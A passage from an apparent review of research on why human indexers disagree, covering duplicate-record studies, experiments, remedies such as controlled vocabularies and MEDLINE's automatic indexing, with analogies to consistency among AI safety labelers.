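The difference between the journals comes mainly from the length of the lists. The two organizations shared nearly the same number of terms per article, 2.2 in the agronomy journal and 2.6 in the other. But they gave the agronomy articles about nine terms each and the others fewer than six, so the agronomy lists had more unmatched terms.

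Many of the mismatches arose because the thesaurus contained near-synonyms. For the same concept in the same article, one organization used "planting date" and the other "sowing date," or one used "crop density" and the other "plant density." In other cases the indexers worked at different levels of detail. CAB indexed an article under "rumen gases," while the American library listed the three gases separately and left out the collective term. For another article, CAB listed five species of grass and the library gave only the botanical family.

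House rules also contributed to the differences in indexing. The American library required scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterward, contrary to the instructions in the thesaurus. CAB's indexers chose terms for the printed indexes first, then added others for online searching. Searchers had the thesaurus but usually not these rules, so they could not have predicted which name to look under.

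The table collects the main rates. The Hooper scores in its last two rows are the estimates from average term counts.

| Year | Database or institutions | Sample | Terms compared | Hooper | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | MEDLINE | 760 articles | Check tags | 74.7% | |
| 1983 | MEDLINE | 760 articles | Places | 56.6% | |
| 1983 | MEDLINE | 760 articles | Main headings | 48.2% | |
| 1983 | MEDLINE | 760 articles | All headings and check tags | 55.4% | |
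| 1991 | Information Science Abstracts | 496 entries | All terms | 48.1% | |
| 2000 | PsycINFO | 60 pairs | Overall mean | 50.4% | 60.8% |
| 2013 | LILACS | 97 pairs | All terms | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| 1991 | Library of Congress and British Library | 82 titles | Exact matches | 16% | |
| 1991 | Library of Congress and British Library | 82 titles | Partial matches | 36% | |
| 1991 | National Agricultural Library and CAB | 185 agronomy articles | Terms other than places | about 13% | 24% |
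| 1991 | National Agricultural Library and CAB | 51 animal physiology and nutrition articles | Terms other than places | about 29% | 45% |

Indexers within a single organization agreed on roughly half of their terms by Hooper's measure. Between organizations, exact agreement was usually well under a third, even with a shared vocabulary. The size of the drop is uncertain because the studies cover different subjects and count terms differently, but the same kind of drop appears within a single database, LILACS, when measured by one method.

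Two contractors hired to apply the same written safety policy are in a similar position to the two agricultural organizations. Each will probably make its own decisions about cases the policy doesn't cover, and its labelers will learn those decisions from their supervisors. If the indexing pattern holds, which is again an inference, labelers will agree more within a contractor than between contractors. A developer who measures agreement only within each contractor would miss this difference.

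### What the duplicates leave unexplained

A pair of finished records shows which terms two indexers chose but not how they chose them. "Planting date" and "sowing date" clearly express the same idea in different terms. But when one indexer's term has no counterpart in the other's list, the second indexer may have overlooked the topic or judged it too minor to include. Reich and Biever found such differences in the choice of concepts difficult to analyze.

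Causes are also hard to separate because nobody assigned the documents to the indexers at random. In LILACS, documents with an abstract had a median Hooper score of 33%, against 18% for those without. Perhaps reading the same abstract leads indexers to pick the same topics, but journal articles also scored higher than reports and monographs, at 32% against 18%, and they are presumably more likely to have abstracts. Moreno Fernández and colleagues tested each factor separately, so they could not tell which of the two mattered.

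Median consistency in LILACS was 20% for documents in Spanish and 50% for those in other languages, although Funk and Reid found no effect of language in MEDLINE. The test statistics imply that only 14 of the 97 LILACS documents were in other languages. If most of those 14 were indexed twice within one country, the apparent effect of language may be an effect of where the indexers worked.

The two records in a pair also may not always be independent. An indexer who comes across an earlier record might copy its terms, which would inflate agreement. The same person might also index an article twice without remembering it, and the pair would then measure self-consistency instead of agreement between two people. Both are more likely within one organization than between two, so they could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of study.

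Duplicate records don't show which indexer did the better job. When one record lists a topic that the other lacks, its indexer may have been more thorough or may have included something that the article only mentions in passing.

With just two indexers per document, a researcher also can't tell an unusual indexer from a difficult document. If one record has 4 terms and the other has 12, the first indexer may always assign few terms, or the article may be one that any two people would index differently. A developer can separate these cases by recording which labeler gave each label, if the same labelers judge many of the same items.

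## Experiments on why indexers disagree

Duplicate records mix several causes of disagreement. In an experiment, a researcher can give everyone the same material and decide who takes part, which vocabulary they use and what instructions they get. But most of these experiments are small, and the participants know they are in a study.

### The early record

Leonard's *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (1977) reviewed the first two decades of this research, and Karen Markey published another review in 1984. Most of the studies they covered were student theses. According to Iivonen, average agreement ranged from 12.6% to 65% in Leonard's 34 studies and from 4% to 82% in Markey's 25. Most averages were between about 30% and 40%.

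Part of this range comes from different formulas, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the people, the documents and the rules. Researchers linked agreement to the number of terms assigned, the indexers' experience, the length and subject of the document, and whether a topic was central to it. They also linked it to features of the vocabulary, such as how simple it was and how well it covered the subject. Some of these links are shaky. For example, indexers agreed more on shorter documents in the early studies, but length made no difference in MEDLINE.

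Unanimity is rare in larger groups. In 1981 Aslib, a British association for information management, had 16 volunteers index material from *New Scientist* in their own words, with no more than ten terms per article. No term was chosen by all 16 volunteers, and only one was chosen by 15. In a Finnish study that Iivonen describes, ten indexers used 167 different terms for ten books, and only three of those terms were used by all ten indexers.

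When many people index the same document, they normally seem to produce a few popular terms and a great many rare ones. *Syntagmatic relationships and indexing consistency on a larger scale* found roughly this pattern among 64 library students who each assigned up to five terms to the same article. Zunde and Dexter compared Zipf's law, the rule that a few words in a language are very common and most are rare, with the information gained by adding indexers. If they are right, each extra indexer contributes less that is new, but unusual terms keep appearing for a long time. Preference labelers who only choose between two answers can't produce this pattern, but they might well do so if a developer asked them for their reasons.

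### Different words for the same thing

People can disagree about a term simply because a language offers many names for one thing. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people choose spontaneously in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20.

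*Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), an earlier paper by the same group, describes four sets of data in detail. In one experiment, 48 secretarial and high school students saw text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for a typist. Two students used the same main verb for the same correction only 8% of the time, and the three most popular verbs for each operation accounted for only a third of the answers. Students tended to write "add" where a computer manual would have "insert," and "omit" where it would have "delete."

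In another experiment, 337 university students described common objects so that someone else could guess them. A second group of 25 people then read a sample of the descriptions and named the right object about 80% of the time, without a list of possible answers. Seeing whole descriptions, which averaged eight words, made guessing easier, whereas the researchers measured agreement among the students on the first meaningful word alone. Even so, people who chose different words usually described the object well enough for a stranger to recognize it.

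In Lancaster's terms, this is disagreement in translation rather than in conceptual analysis. Iivonen found the same thing among indexers, who agreed considerably more on which concepts to index than on how to express them. A controlled vocabulary should remove some of this disagreement, and average agreement was higher in studies that used one.

But a short list of permitted terms doesn't remove all disagreement. In *Automatic Indexing*, Stevens reports a test at the US National Bureau of Standards with about 20 items and fewer than 100 permitted terms. When one person had given an item a particular term, the chance that another person had done the same was 58.4%. If both people gave each item the same number of terms, that is about 41% by Hooper's measure. They had so few terms to choose from that much of the remaining disagreement was probably about what the items covered and which topics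 deserved a term.

The vocabulary problem is well established across hundreds of participants and very different tasks. It should matter little when a labeler picks the better of two answers, because the form supplies the options. It could matter more for safety labels if labelers have to choose one category of harm from a policy with dozens that overlap.

### What training and knowledge change

Experience seems to make indexers more consistent, but the direct evidence is limited. In a 1962 study by Jacoby and Slamecka, experienced indexers agreed on 16.3% of terms and inexperienced ones on 12.6%, according to Angel's *A Comparison of Descriptive Tagging Practices by Library, Archive, and Museum Professionals* (2013). Only six people took part, so one unusual indexer could account for the difference. Zunde and Dexter also compared categories of indexers and treated the quality of an indexer's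 work separately from consistency.

"Experience" can mean skill in indexing, knowledge of the subject or familiarity with a particular vocabulary. Bertrand and Cellier (1995), in *Psychological approach to indexing*, tried to separate these by comparing four groups. Five professionals normally indexed economics with RAMEAU, a French list of subject headings, and five normally indexed psychology with it. Another five indexed psychology with a different vocabulary, and the fourth group had never indexed anything. The participants indexed university-level books on economics and psychology.

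Bertrand and colleagues (1994), in *Expertise and Strategies in Scientific Documents Indexing*, who appear to describe the same experiment, report that the groups worked in different ways:

- Professionals who knew RAMEAU looked for possible headings while they were still reading.
- Beginners picked out general terms that would get them into the vocabulary quickly, then used the vocabulary to guide their search. The terms they assigned had the least in common with the ideas they had identified.
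- Professionals used to another vocabulary analyzed the books more deeply and chose more terms, but had trouble converting their ideas into headings.

The last group were skilled indexers, but their skill did not transfer completely. Their longer lists would also have lowered their measured agreement with the RAMEAU users.

Subject knowledge also affects which ideas indexers identify. Bertrand and colleagues (1996), in *Expertise and Strategies for the Identification of the Main Ideas*, had 20 indexers write down the main ideas of four books before choosing any headings. Those who didn't know the field found fewer ideas and relied on surface features of the text. Indexers who already knew the indexing vocabulary identified some ideas faster because those ideas had headings. This supports the objection that an indexing language influences conceptual analysis as well as translation.

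These experiments explain how differently trained people can produce different lists. They are weaker evidence on how much training raises agreement, because their main results concern strategies and numbers of terms. People who know more do not always converge. In Furnas and colleagues' fourth data set, 24 cooks gave key words to 188 recipes. The eight experts, who taught cooking classes, used 303 different words, while the eight intermediate cooks used 220 and the eight novices 252. Furnas and colleagues speculate that experts have a large specialized vocabulary and novices a haphazard one.

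Doctors who label medical answers may similarly notice problems that crowd workers miss, then disagree about how serious those problems are. If so, expertise would change what labelers disagree about, but wouldn't necessarily make them disagree less.

### Four experts and one report

The most revealing experiment, though one of the smallest, comes from *Indexing as Problem Solving* (David, Giroux and colleagues, 1995), which studied four experienced indexers from the same environmental document center in Quebec. They had similar training, followed the same procedures and used the same thesaurus of about 900 terms every day. If shared training and vocabulary were enough for agreement, these four should have agreed.

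One of their documents was a report called "Study of Sites for Aerated Ponds." The indexers could give it primary terms for its central topics and secondary terms for its other topics. The first expert gave it two primary terms and no secondary ones. The fourth gave it 17 terms, 13 of them secondary. Agreement among the four by Rolling's measure was 66% on primary terms but only 45% on all terms.

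All four experts used the terms for aerated ponds and wastewater treatment, and the first expert used no others. The fourth expert used 17 terms, including those two, so agreement between the first and fourth experts is 21% by Rolling's measure and 12% by Hooper's. These experts differed mostly in exhaustivity, the number of terms they assigned.

David and colleagues studied why indexers disagree. They had the indexers think aloud as they worked, then showed them a video of themselves and asked for explanations. Finally, each indexer commented on the others' lists. The experts differed in what they considered a good result. They went about the work in much the same way, though the researchers had expected their procedures to differ.

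The first expert wanted to keep irrelevant documents out of search results and, when uncertain about a term, preferred "putting nothing." The fourth wanted nothing in the document to go unnoticed. The third tried to arrange the terms into something like a sentence and put "evaluation" near the top, because a searcher who had already found several records on aerated ponds could use the word to tell them apart. Two colleagues objected that "evaluation" was too general to deserve that position.

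The indexers disagreed even though they knew the rules. They agreed that the second expert's list best followed professional norms, under which a good list has 8 to 11 terms. They could often work out why a colleague had departed from those norms, and could explain their own departures. David and colleagues conclude that indexing is an "ill-defined problem," meaning that the person solving it must partly decide what counts as a solution. With experience, indexers turn the rules they learned into personal priorities.

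Four people and one document reported in detail can't establish how common this is. People may also tidy up their reasons when explaining them, though the recordings of their work provide some check. The experiment does show that indexers can still disagree when their training, workplace, vocabulary and procedure are much the same.

Experienced safety labelers could split in the same way. One might flag every doubtful answer for fear of missing a harmful one, while another flags only clear violations to avoid blocking useful advice. If both already know the policy, more training in it would do little, because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

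### Pictures and novels

Some material leaves more room for interpretation than a technical report. A photograph of a harbor might be about fishing, the town or the weather, and it has no concluding section that an indexer could check.

Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), in *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, had different indexers at the library assign terms from a controlled vocabulary to the same images. Agreement ranged from 10.8% to 48.0% and differed little between photographs and other kinds of pictures. The indexers gave each image 3.8 terms on average, but individual indexers' averages ranged from 2.5 to 4.7.

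Agreement tended to rise with the number of terms in Wales, whereas it fell in LILACS. This may be because the lists in Wales were very short, so an extra term often named an obvious feature that a colleague had also chosen. In longer lists, an extra term is more likely to name something marginal. But the Wales study was small and covered a single institution, so the tendency could be due to chance.

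In Angel's study, a total of 90 librarians, archivists and museum staff tagged 20 images online in their own words. Their only instruction was a question asking what descriptive metadata they would apply. Agreement among the three professions was 19.8% for book covers, 16.5% for photographs, 14.0% for archival documents and 13.4% for pottery. These figures measure agreement between whole professions, so they can't be compared with scores for pairs of individuals.

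The book cover probably scored highest because it has a title on it. Text alone isn't enough, however, since the archival documents scored almost as low as the pottery. For the pottery, some participants relied on what they already knew, some on the introduction to the task, and some on a quick search, so they were describing the same picture from different evidence. Safety labelers could have the same problem if some of them look up an unfamiliar chemical and others don't.

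An experiment with novels provides better evidence on ambiguity, because the same people indexed several books with the same vocabulary. Saarti (2000), in *Kirjastoammattilaiset ja kirjastonkäyttäjät kaunokirjallisuuden sisällönkuvailuina*, recruited 30 people at five Finnish public libraries, half staff and half patrons. Everyone summarized and indexed the same five novels, using a thesaurus made for fiction. Individual lists ranged from 3 to 52 terms and averaged 12.

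Agreement averaged 16.1%, with 19.9% among library staff and 12.4% among patrons. Staff who had indexed fiction before were the most consistent, which supports the idea that practice improves consistency, although they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

The 30 participants used 122 different terms for a detective novel by Georges Simenon and 196 for Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. Saarti concludes that a novel's complexity affects its indexing. Five books are too few to measure that effect, but the same participants indexed both novels with the same thesaurus, so differences in training or vocabulary can't explain the gap.

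The summaries help explain the low agreement. Some participants retold the plot or described the themes, while others placed the novel in its author's career, described the experience of reading it, or judged its merits. They were answering different questions about the book, and sharing a thesaurus doesn't prevent that. If labeling works similarly, labelers will agree less about which of two poems is better than about which of two replies gives the correct dosage of a drug.

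### The same indexer months later

Two indexers may disagree because they work in consistently different ways, or because either of them might choose differently on another day. Having the same person repeat the task can separate these causes.

In *A study of indexer consistency*, Hurwitz (1969) had indexers re-index book chapters they had first indexed four to six months earlier. For comparison, other chapters were re-indexed by a second person with a similar subject background and experience. Both indexings of a chapter used the same list of subject headings, and Hurwitz counted identical terms as a share of all the terms assigned. The delay reduced the chance that indexers would remember their earlier terms and repeat them.

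Iivonen reports that indexers agree with themselves clearly more often than with one another, on both concepts and terms. Raya Fidel found a similar difference among people choosing search terms, especially for hard requests. People therefore kept to their own ways of handling hard requests, rather than just becoming more erratic.

In the text-editing experiment by Furnas and colleagues, each student saw two examples of every kind of correction. The same student used the same verb for both examples 34% of the time, while two different students used the same verb 8% of the time. If all the students had drawn verbs at random from the same pool, the two figures would have been about equal. The difference suggests that students had personal habits, though they may also have remembered what they had just written.

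Still, 34% is low. Students changed their verb about two times in three, within a single task and for nearly identical corrections. Much of the variation was therefore within each person, though part of it may have come from differences between the examples, which were similar in kind but used different text.

The evidence that stable habits cause disagreement is fairly strong, but how much they contribute in professional indexing is less certain. A developer can run a version of Hurwitz's experiment on preference labels by giving labelers some of the same comparisons again after several months. If labelers reverse many of their own choices, different values can't fully explain the original disagreement between them. If they repeat their choices and still disagree with colleagues, asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help.

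### Essence, rules or purposes

Theorists of indexing disagree about what these results mean. Robert Fugmann proposed axioms under which an indexer's job is to select the essence of a document and describe it faithfully, in terms a searcher could predict. If a document has an essence that doesn't depend on who is looking for it, two indexers who choose different topics can't both have done the job properly.

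The experiments suggest that indexers agree more on a document's central topics than on its other topics. The four experts in Quebec all identified aerated ponds and wastewater as topics, and they agreed much better on primary terms than on the full lists. MEDLINE's indexers also agreed more on central topics. Saarti extracted a core description of about 10 to 15 terms for each novel, but this is weaker evidence because counting the most popular terms will produce a core from almost any set of lists. Agreement among people with the same training could also come from the training rather than the document.

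There is some evidence for right answers in a narrower sense. In 1993, Svenonius and McGarry studied 100 books to test whether assigning Library of Congress Subject Headings has a clear right and wrong at least 80% of the time. They concluded that objectivity is possible, and recommended better links between headings, more notes on what each heading covers, and better training. Yet in Tonta's study, catalogers at the Library of Congress and the British Library seldom assigned exactly the same headings. If both results hold, many mismatches were probably mistakes or differences in local practice, and neither deserves to be preserved as a point of view.

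In 1990, Bernd Frohmann blamed the disagreement on vague rules. Indexers told to express the subject of a text in a concise statement must each interpret that instruction for themselves. He argued that the profession should write rules precise enough to justify a choice, to show that another choice is wrong, and to train new indexers. He saw no point in searching indexers' minds for rules that they follow unconsciously.

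This explanation fits the low agreement in Angel's study, where participants got a single open question, and the higher agreement in Quebec, where the indexers shared procedures and a thesaurus. But the two studies also differ in their material, participants and formulas, so the contrast is weak evidence about rules. The Quebec experts also had at least one precise norm, 8 to 11 terms per document, and two of them departed from it by a wide margin. They knew the norm but gave something else priority, so better wording would not have helped, although a supervisor who enforced the norm might have.

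Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, objects to the assumption in much of this research that there is one best way to index a document and that most indexers come close to it. If indexers serve different goals, as Hjørland argues, some of their disagreement is legitimate.

The Quebec interviews support the claim that indexers have different goals in mind, but they don't show that the resulting differences were legitimate. All four indexers worked for the same center and served the same users, who couldn't tell whether a cautious or an inclusive indexer had handled the report they needed. Hjørland's argument applies better to two libraries with different readers than to two colleagues who have each privately chosen a goal.

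A proper test would give indexers different purposes and measure how far their terms diverge. The recipe experiment came close to this by asking half the cooks in each group to write key words for expert cooks and half for novices. Furnas and colleagues saw only small changes in the descriptions. Changing the audience for the object descriptions from a person to a computer also made little difference. These results count against the idea that purpose explains most disagreement, at least for everyday things. However, expert and novice cooks may want a recipe for much the same reason, while a historian and a feminist scholar may want different things from a book on Napoleon.

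Frohmann and Hjørland are closer than they first appear, since Frohmann wanted rules to be consistent with stated purposes, and someone has to choose those purposes before the rules can be written. At the center in Quebec, that would have meant deciding whether it was worse to miss a relevant document or to retrieve an irrelevant one. A developer writing a safety policy also has to decide which kind of error is worse, and labelers will decide for themselves if the policy leaves that open.

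## Trials of remedies for indexer disagreement

Indexing services have tried to reduce disagreement by restricting the terms indexers may use, giving them definitions and rules, checking their work, and letting a program suggest terms or do all the indexing. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but usually with few people, and sometimes while changing two things at once.

### A fixed list of terms

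Average agreement was higher in studies that used a controlled vocabulary than in those that did not. But the difference may not be due to the vocabulary, because the averages come from different studies. An organization that maintains a controlled vocabulary probably also has trained indexers and written rules, either of which could raise agreement. The researchers also used different formulas to calculate agreement.

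A fairer test has the same people index the same documents with and without a list. Korotkin and Oliver did this in 1964, in a study described in a collection of abstracts from NIST, the US standards agency. Ten people, five of them psychologists, indexed 30 abstracts from a psychology journal, assigning three terms to each. Two weeks later they indexed the same abstracts again with an alphabetical list of suggested terms, and their agreement rose significantly. Everyone assigned three terms per abstract both times, so the gain can't have come from people choosing more similar numbers of terms.

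Everyone also used the list second, so practice may have increased agreement. But people who remembered their first answers would have repeated their first disagreements, so the list probably caused most of the improvement. The psychologists did not agree with one another significantly more than the others did, though a test with five people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit from knowing the subject.

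### Lists that instruct and lists that suggest

In 1963 Vladimir Slamecka distinguished between indexing aids that prescribe terms and aids that suggest them. A prescriptive aid determines which synonym to use and how specific to be. For example, it might require "sowing date" whenever an article mentions a planting date. A suggestive aid lists related terms, such as "germination," that the indexer may add.

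In a 1963 experiment with patents, Slamecka and Jacoby compared prescriptive and suggestive indexing aids (*Effect of indexing aids on the reliability of indexers*). Two prescriptive lists raised consistency, but a suggestive thesaurus did not, probably because each suggestion gives indexers another decision to make. If the thesaurus suggests "germination" and only one of two indexers adds it, the suggestion has created a mismatch.

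Almost fifty years later, Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva got a result in the same direction. They built three Spanish vocabularies for information science from the same terms. The first was a plain list, in which synonyms pointed to the permitted term. The second was a standard thesaurus, which also showed broader, narrower and related terms. The third added a scope note explaining each term's meaning. Fifty-four students and nine professional indexers, all new to the vocabularies, each used one to index three abstracts.

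Average agreement was 39.5% with the plain list, 29.8% with the annotated thesaurus and 27.7% with the standard one. Much of the difference comes from the nine professionals, who count as much in these averages as each group of 18 students. Their agreement was 55.7% with the list, 31.3% with the standard thesaurus and 23.7% with the annotated one, but only three of them used each vocabulary. Among the students, agreement was nearly the same with the list (34.2%) and the annotated thesaurus (31.9%). Second-year students did equally well with the list and the standard thesaurus, and fifth-year students did best with the annotated one.

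The abstract affected agreement more than the vocabulary did. Fourth-year students with the plain list agreed on 59% of terms for an abstract about research on information retrieval, but on only 28% for one about users of a database. Agreement also varied widely among pairs of indexers, from 12% to 100% for second-year students using the list on the retrieval abstract.

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva could not tell how much of the disagreement came from how indexers read the abstracts and how much from how they converted ideas into permitted terms. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that a thesaurus makes indexers less consistent, but it is evidence against the assumption that a richer tool will make them more consistent, especially when they are new to it.

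The same distinction could apply to safety labeling, although no one has tested this on indexers and labelers together. An instruction to label any recipe for a toxic gas as unsafe, whatever the user's stated reason, is prescriptive. A list of factors to consider is suggestive, and labelers may weigh them differently.

### Definitions, rules and supervision

Defining a term seems an obvious remedy when indexers disagree about what it covers. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* reports that Svenonius and McGarry recommended more scope notes after studying subject headings. However, their study tested whether headings could be right or wrong, not whether scope notes make indexers more consistent.

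Michèle Hudon tested definitions in a 1998 experiment that Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe. Novice indexers indexed twelve abstracts using a standard thesaurus, the same thesaurus with definitions, or a version with definitions but no links between terms. Adding definitions to the standard thesaurus did not raise agreement on the full lists of terms. For the main term alone, agreement was higher with the added definitions for seven of the twelve abstracts and higher with the version without links for eight, but chance could easily produce such results.

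Definitions may do so little partly because they help only when indexers disagree about a term's meaning. A scope note for "aerated ponds" doesn't help an indexer decide whether to assign a term to a topic that takes up two paragraphs of a report.

Rules can specify which parts of a document to index. In an experiment with 75 chemical patents, also summarized by NIST, indexers had to index each patent's title and claims but could use their own judgment about the rest. The number of terms they assigned varied less for the required parts. This result fits the idea that people differ less when they have a rule for what to index, although titles and claims may just be easier to index than long technical descriptions.

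Barbara Kyle's 1962 analysis covered two indexers who knew her classification system well. They used it on 246 political science titles and agreed on 70%. Kyle attributed 12 of the remaining 30 percentage points to indexers not paying attention to the rules, and 18 to difficulties in using the system, including cases where the indexers chose the same symbols but put them in a different order. More training might have reduced the first group of disagreements, but the second needed better rules. A developer could sort labelers' disagreements in the same way before deciding whether to retrain the labelers or rewrite the policy.

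Indexers can still disagree a great deal after thorough training and checking. The Cardiovascular Literature Project, which indexed articles on drugs and the heart, trained subject specialists with a manual that contained 234 main headings, detailed instructions and many examples. Checkers then compared the indexing with the original articles. Over three years, the project indexed 171 papers twice, sometimes with the same indexer and sometimes with different ones. MacMillan and Welt reported in 1961 that the two versions differed too much to be matched up for 55 of these papers. The project had no similar group of untrained indexers for comparison, so we can't tell how much worse the results would have been without the manual.

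Some services found it more practical to drop distinctions that indexers couldn't make reliably. In the 1960s, several technical databases used role indicators, codes that showed what part a term played in a document, such as whether a chemical was a raw material or a product. The University of Dayton, which ran such a system for the US Air Force, could not define the roles unambiguously because its documents came from so many fields. A thesis on the same system recommended abandoning the roles. F. W. Lancaster, who studied a Navy system with similar problems, suggested keeping only roles that were clearly mutually exclusive.

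Developers who write safety policies with several grades of harm may face the same choice. If labelers can't reliably tell "moderate" from "serious," merging the two grades will make their labels match more often, but it will also discard whatever information the distinction carried, just as a database without roles can no longer separate raw materials from products.

### Suggestions from a program

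A program can give every indexer the same short list of candidate terms for a document. *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012) tested this with HIVE, a program that suggests terms from several controlled vocabularies at once. The researchers recruited 31 librarians, programmers and other information professionals at workshops about the program. Participants indexed scientific records unaided, using their own keywords, and also with HIVE, by marking which of its suggested terms were relevant.

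*HIVEing* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2014), a later paper on the experiment, reports that consistency increased by 22 percent on Rolling's measure and 25 percent on Hooper's. But participants received the controlled vocabularies and the suggestions together, so either could have produced the gain. A third task, with the vocabularies but no suggestions, would have separated their effects. People who attend a workshop about a program may also be unusually willing to accept its suggestions.

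An older test came closer to isolating the effect of a computer aid. In 1981 Marcetich and Schuyler measured consistency on 50 articles at the National Library of Medicine. According to Mork and colleagues, consistency excluding check tags was 39% for manual indexing and 43% with the computer. If scores varied between articles as much as they did in the Latin American database LILACS, a four-point difference on 50 articles could easily be due to chance.

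The library tried again in 2002 with the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), a program that suggests MeSH headings. Ten volunteers indexed 272 articles, each taking one issue of a journal in their own field (National Library of Medicine, *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI*, 2002). MTI suggested about 26 headings per article, based on the title and abstract. The indexers' final lists averaged 14 headings, about 8 of which MTI had suggested.

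On average, 29% of MTI's suggestions for an article appeared in the finished record, where they made up 55% of the headings. The suggestions included 81% of the starred headings, which mark an article's main points. For an article about an operation to help children with spina bifida manage their bowels, MTI suggested five of the six starred headings but only 11 of the 18 headings overall.

The indexers were lukewarm about the suggested terms. They liked clicking on a term instead of typing it, but complained that many suggestions were too general. The list gave them a new idea for only 5% of the articles. Some worried about being misled, and one wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed."

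Consistency can be a misleading measure of any suggestion tool, because two indexers who accept the same poor suggestion will agree with each other. The 2002 trial couldn't show whether this happened, because only one person indexed each article. Labelers who see an AI model's verdict before giving their own may likewise agree more because they are copying the model.

### From suggestions to automatic indexing

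MEDLINE's indexers gradually came to use MTI more, consulting it for 16% of the articles they indexed in 2002 and 62% in 2014, according to Mork and colleagues. Contract indexers were paid by the article, so they had no reason to consult a tool that slowed them down. Library staff thought MTI also helped new indexers become productive sooner, but some experienced indexers rarely used it because they were faster without it.

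In 2011 the library began using MTI to index journals on which the program did particularly well, with a person then adding missed terms and removing wrong ones. In 2014 Mork and colleagues used Hooper's measure to compare MTI's terms with the human indexers' final choices. The table shows their results beside the agreement between human indexers that Funk and Reid found in 1983.

| Terms compared | Two human indexers, 1983 | MTI and human indexers, all journals, 2014 | MTI and human indexers, selected journals, 2014 |
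|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 760 | 673,125 | 27,068 |
| Check tags | 74.7% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| All headings and check tags | 55.4% | 40.9% | 54.0% |

Across all journals, MTI's terms matched those of human indexers less closely than human indexers had matched each other. In the selected journals, MTI did about as well as a second human indexer. That comparison overstates MTI's performance, however, because people who correct MTI's list tend to keep many of its terms. Even in the other journals, indexers could consult MTI before choosing terms.

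MTI's agreement with the indexers on all headings and check tags had still risen, from about 23% in the 2002 trial (a figure implied by the trial's totals) to 41% in 2014. Part of the gain came from making fewer bad suggestions. Between 2007 and 2014, the share of MTI's suggestions that indexers used rose from 30% to 60%, while the share of the indexers' terms that MTI found rose only from 52% to 56%.

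The library began a pilot of fully automatic indexing in 2019 and extended it to 40% of MEDLINE's journals by 2021, according to Giustini and colleagues. It made automatic indexing the normal method in 2022, still using a largely rule-based program. In 2024 it replaced that program with MTIX, a neural network. People now review selected records, particularly in high-impact subject areas and on topics users often search for.

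### The same omission every time

A program with fixed settings gives an article the same terms every time it runs. It therefore scores 100% on the usual measure of self-consistency, which no human indexer can match. But this score doesn't measure whether the terms are right or whether any are missing.

MTI often missed terms because it processed only the title and abstract. In one example from Mork and colleagues, the title and abstract mentioned only "rats," but the full article specified male Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain. A human indexer would have assigned Male, Rats, and Rats, Sprague-Dawley, but MTI had only enough information to assign Rats.

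Suppose 100 articles describe experiments on male rats, but none of their abstracts gives the animals' sex. If two human indexers each independently remember to add the tag Male 80% of the time, they will make the same decision on only about 68 of the articles. A program that reads just the abstracts will leave the tag off all 100 every time it runs. A search for Male will find about 80 of the articles if either person indexed them and none if the program did, even though the program is more consistent.

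Several studies that Giustini and colleagues reviewed found that MTI did better with full text. However, the library doesn't subscribe to every journal in MEDLINE, and some journals don't allow programs to process their articles. Full text also wouldn't address other causes of omission. Mork and colleagues found that MTI had often identified a correct term but scored it too low to include. Their early experiments with machine learning worked well only for some of the most common headings, because most MeSH headings had too few examples to learn from.

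Librarians have continued to find gaps since automatic indexing became the norm. In 2025 Amar-Zifkin and colleagues concluded that it often misses important concepts and may compromise the results of literature searches. Askin and colleagues studied its effect on the filters that people reviewing medical evidence use to exclude animal studies. A filter that relies on the check tag for humans will also exclude any human study that lacks the tag. By 2023, librarians had also reported that MTI favored the male tag over the female one.

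Some of these problems remain with MTIX. It gave the heading Malus, the botanical name for apple, to 135 of 1,705 records that used "apple" figuratively or as part of a name. Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications on the library's programs and concluded in 2026 that MTIX was a marked improvement but not yet fully equivalent to human indexing.

Errors like these can be harder to notice than disagreement between people. When one indexer includes a term and another doesn't, the mismatch shows that something needs checking, but a program that always makes the same mistake produces no mismatch unless somebody compares its work with another source. An AI model that labels answers for safety could also repeat its mistakes, so comparing two of its runs would be a poor test of its labels.

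### Finding a document under several terms

Search systems can also reduce the effect of indexer disagreement without reducing the disagreement itself. A cross-reference from "planting date" to "sowing date" lets a searcher who thinks of one term find documents under the other. In the plain list that Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built, 1,019 of the 2,455 terms existed only to direct people to a permitted term. Furnas and colleagues had found that two people rarely choose the same word for a thing, and they recommended going much further by having computer systems recognize every name that people actually use for it.

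PubMed, the library's public search service for MEDLINE, does some of this automatically. It matches a searcher's words to MeSH headings, adds those headings to the search, and normally includes the narrower headings under each one. This helps when indexers work at different levels of detail. For example, one organization indexed an article under "rumen gases", while another listed the three gases separately. A search for the broader term would find both records if the vocabulary placed the three gases under it.

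Searching the text of a record along with its headings offers another way to find it. Gross and Taylor, in *What Have We Got to Lose*, found that more than a third of the records retrieved by keyword searches in library catalogs had the keyword only in a subject heading, so the searches would have missed those records without subject headings. Conversely, a word in the title can lead a searcher to a document whose indexer left out the expected heading.

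In a 2003 competition in searching the genetics literature, one team combined a standard text-ranking method with searches for gene names in the MeSH fields. Mork and colleagues report that the combination scored 71.5% higher than text ranking alone on a measure of how near the top a system places relevant documents.

Broader searches also bring in more irrelevant documents. The University of Dayton found this with its role indicators, according to the summary from NIST. Searchers who specified a role missed relevant reports that indexers had given a different role. They could avoid this by including every possible role, but then they retrieved more of the irrelevant reports that the roles were supposed to keep out.

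## Whether disagreement harms search results

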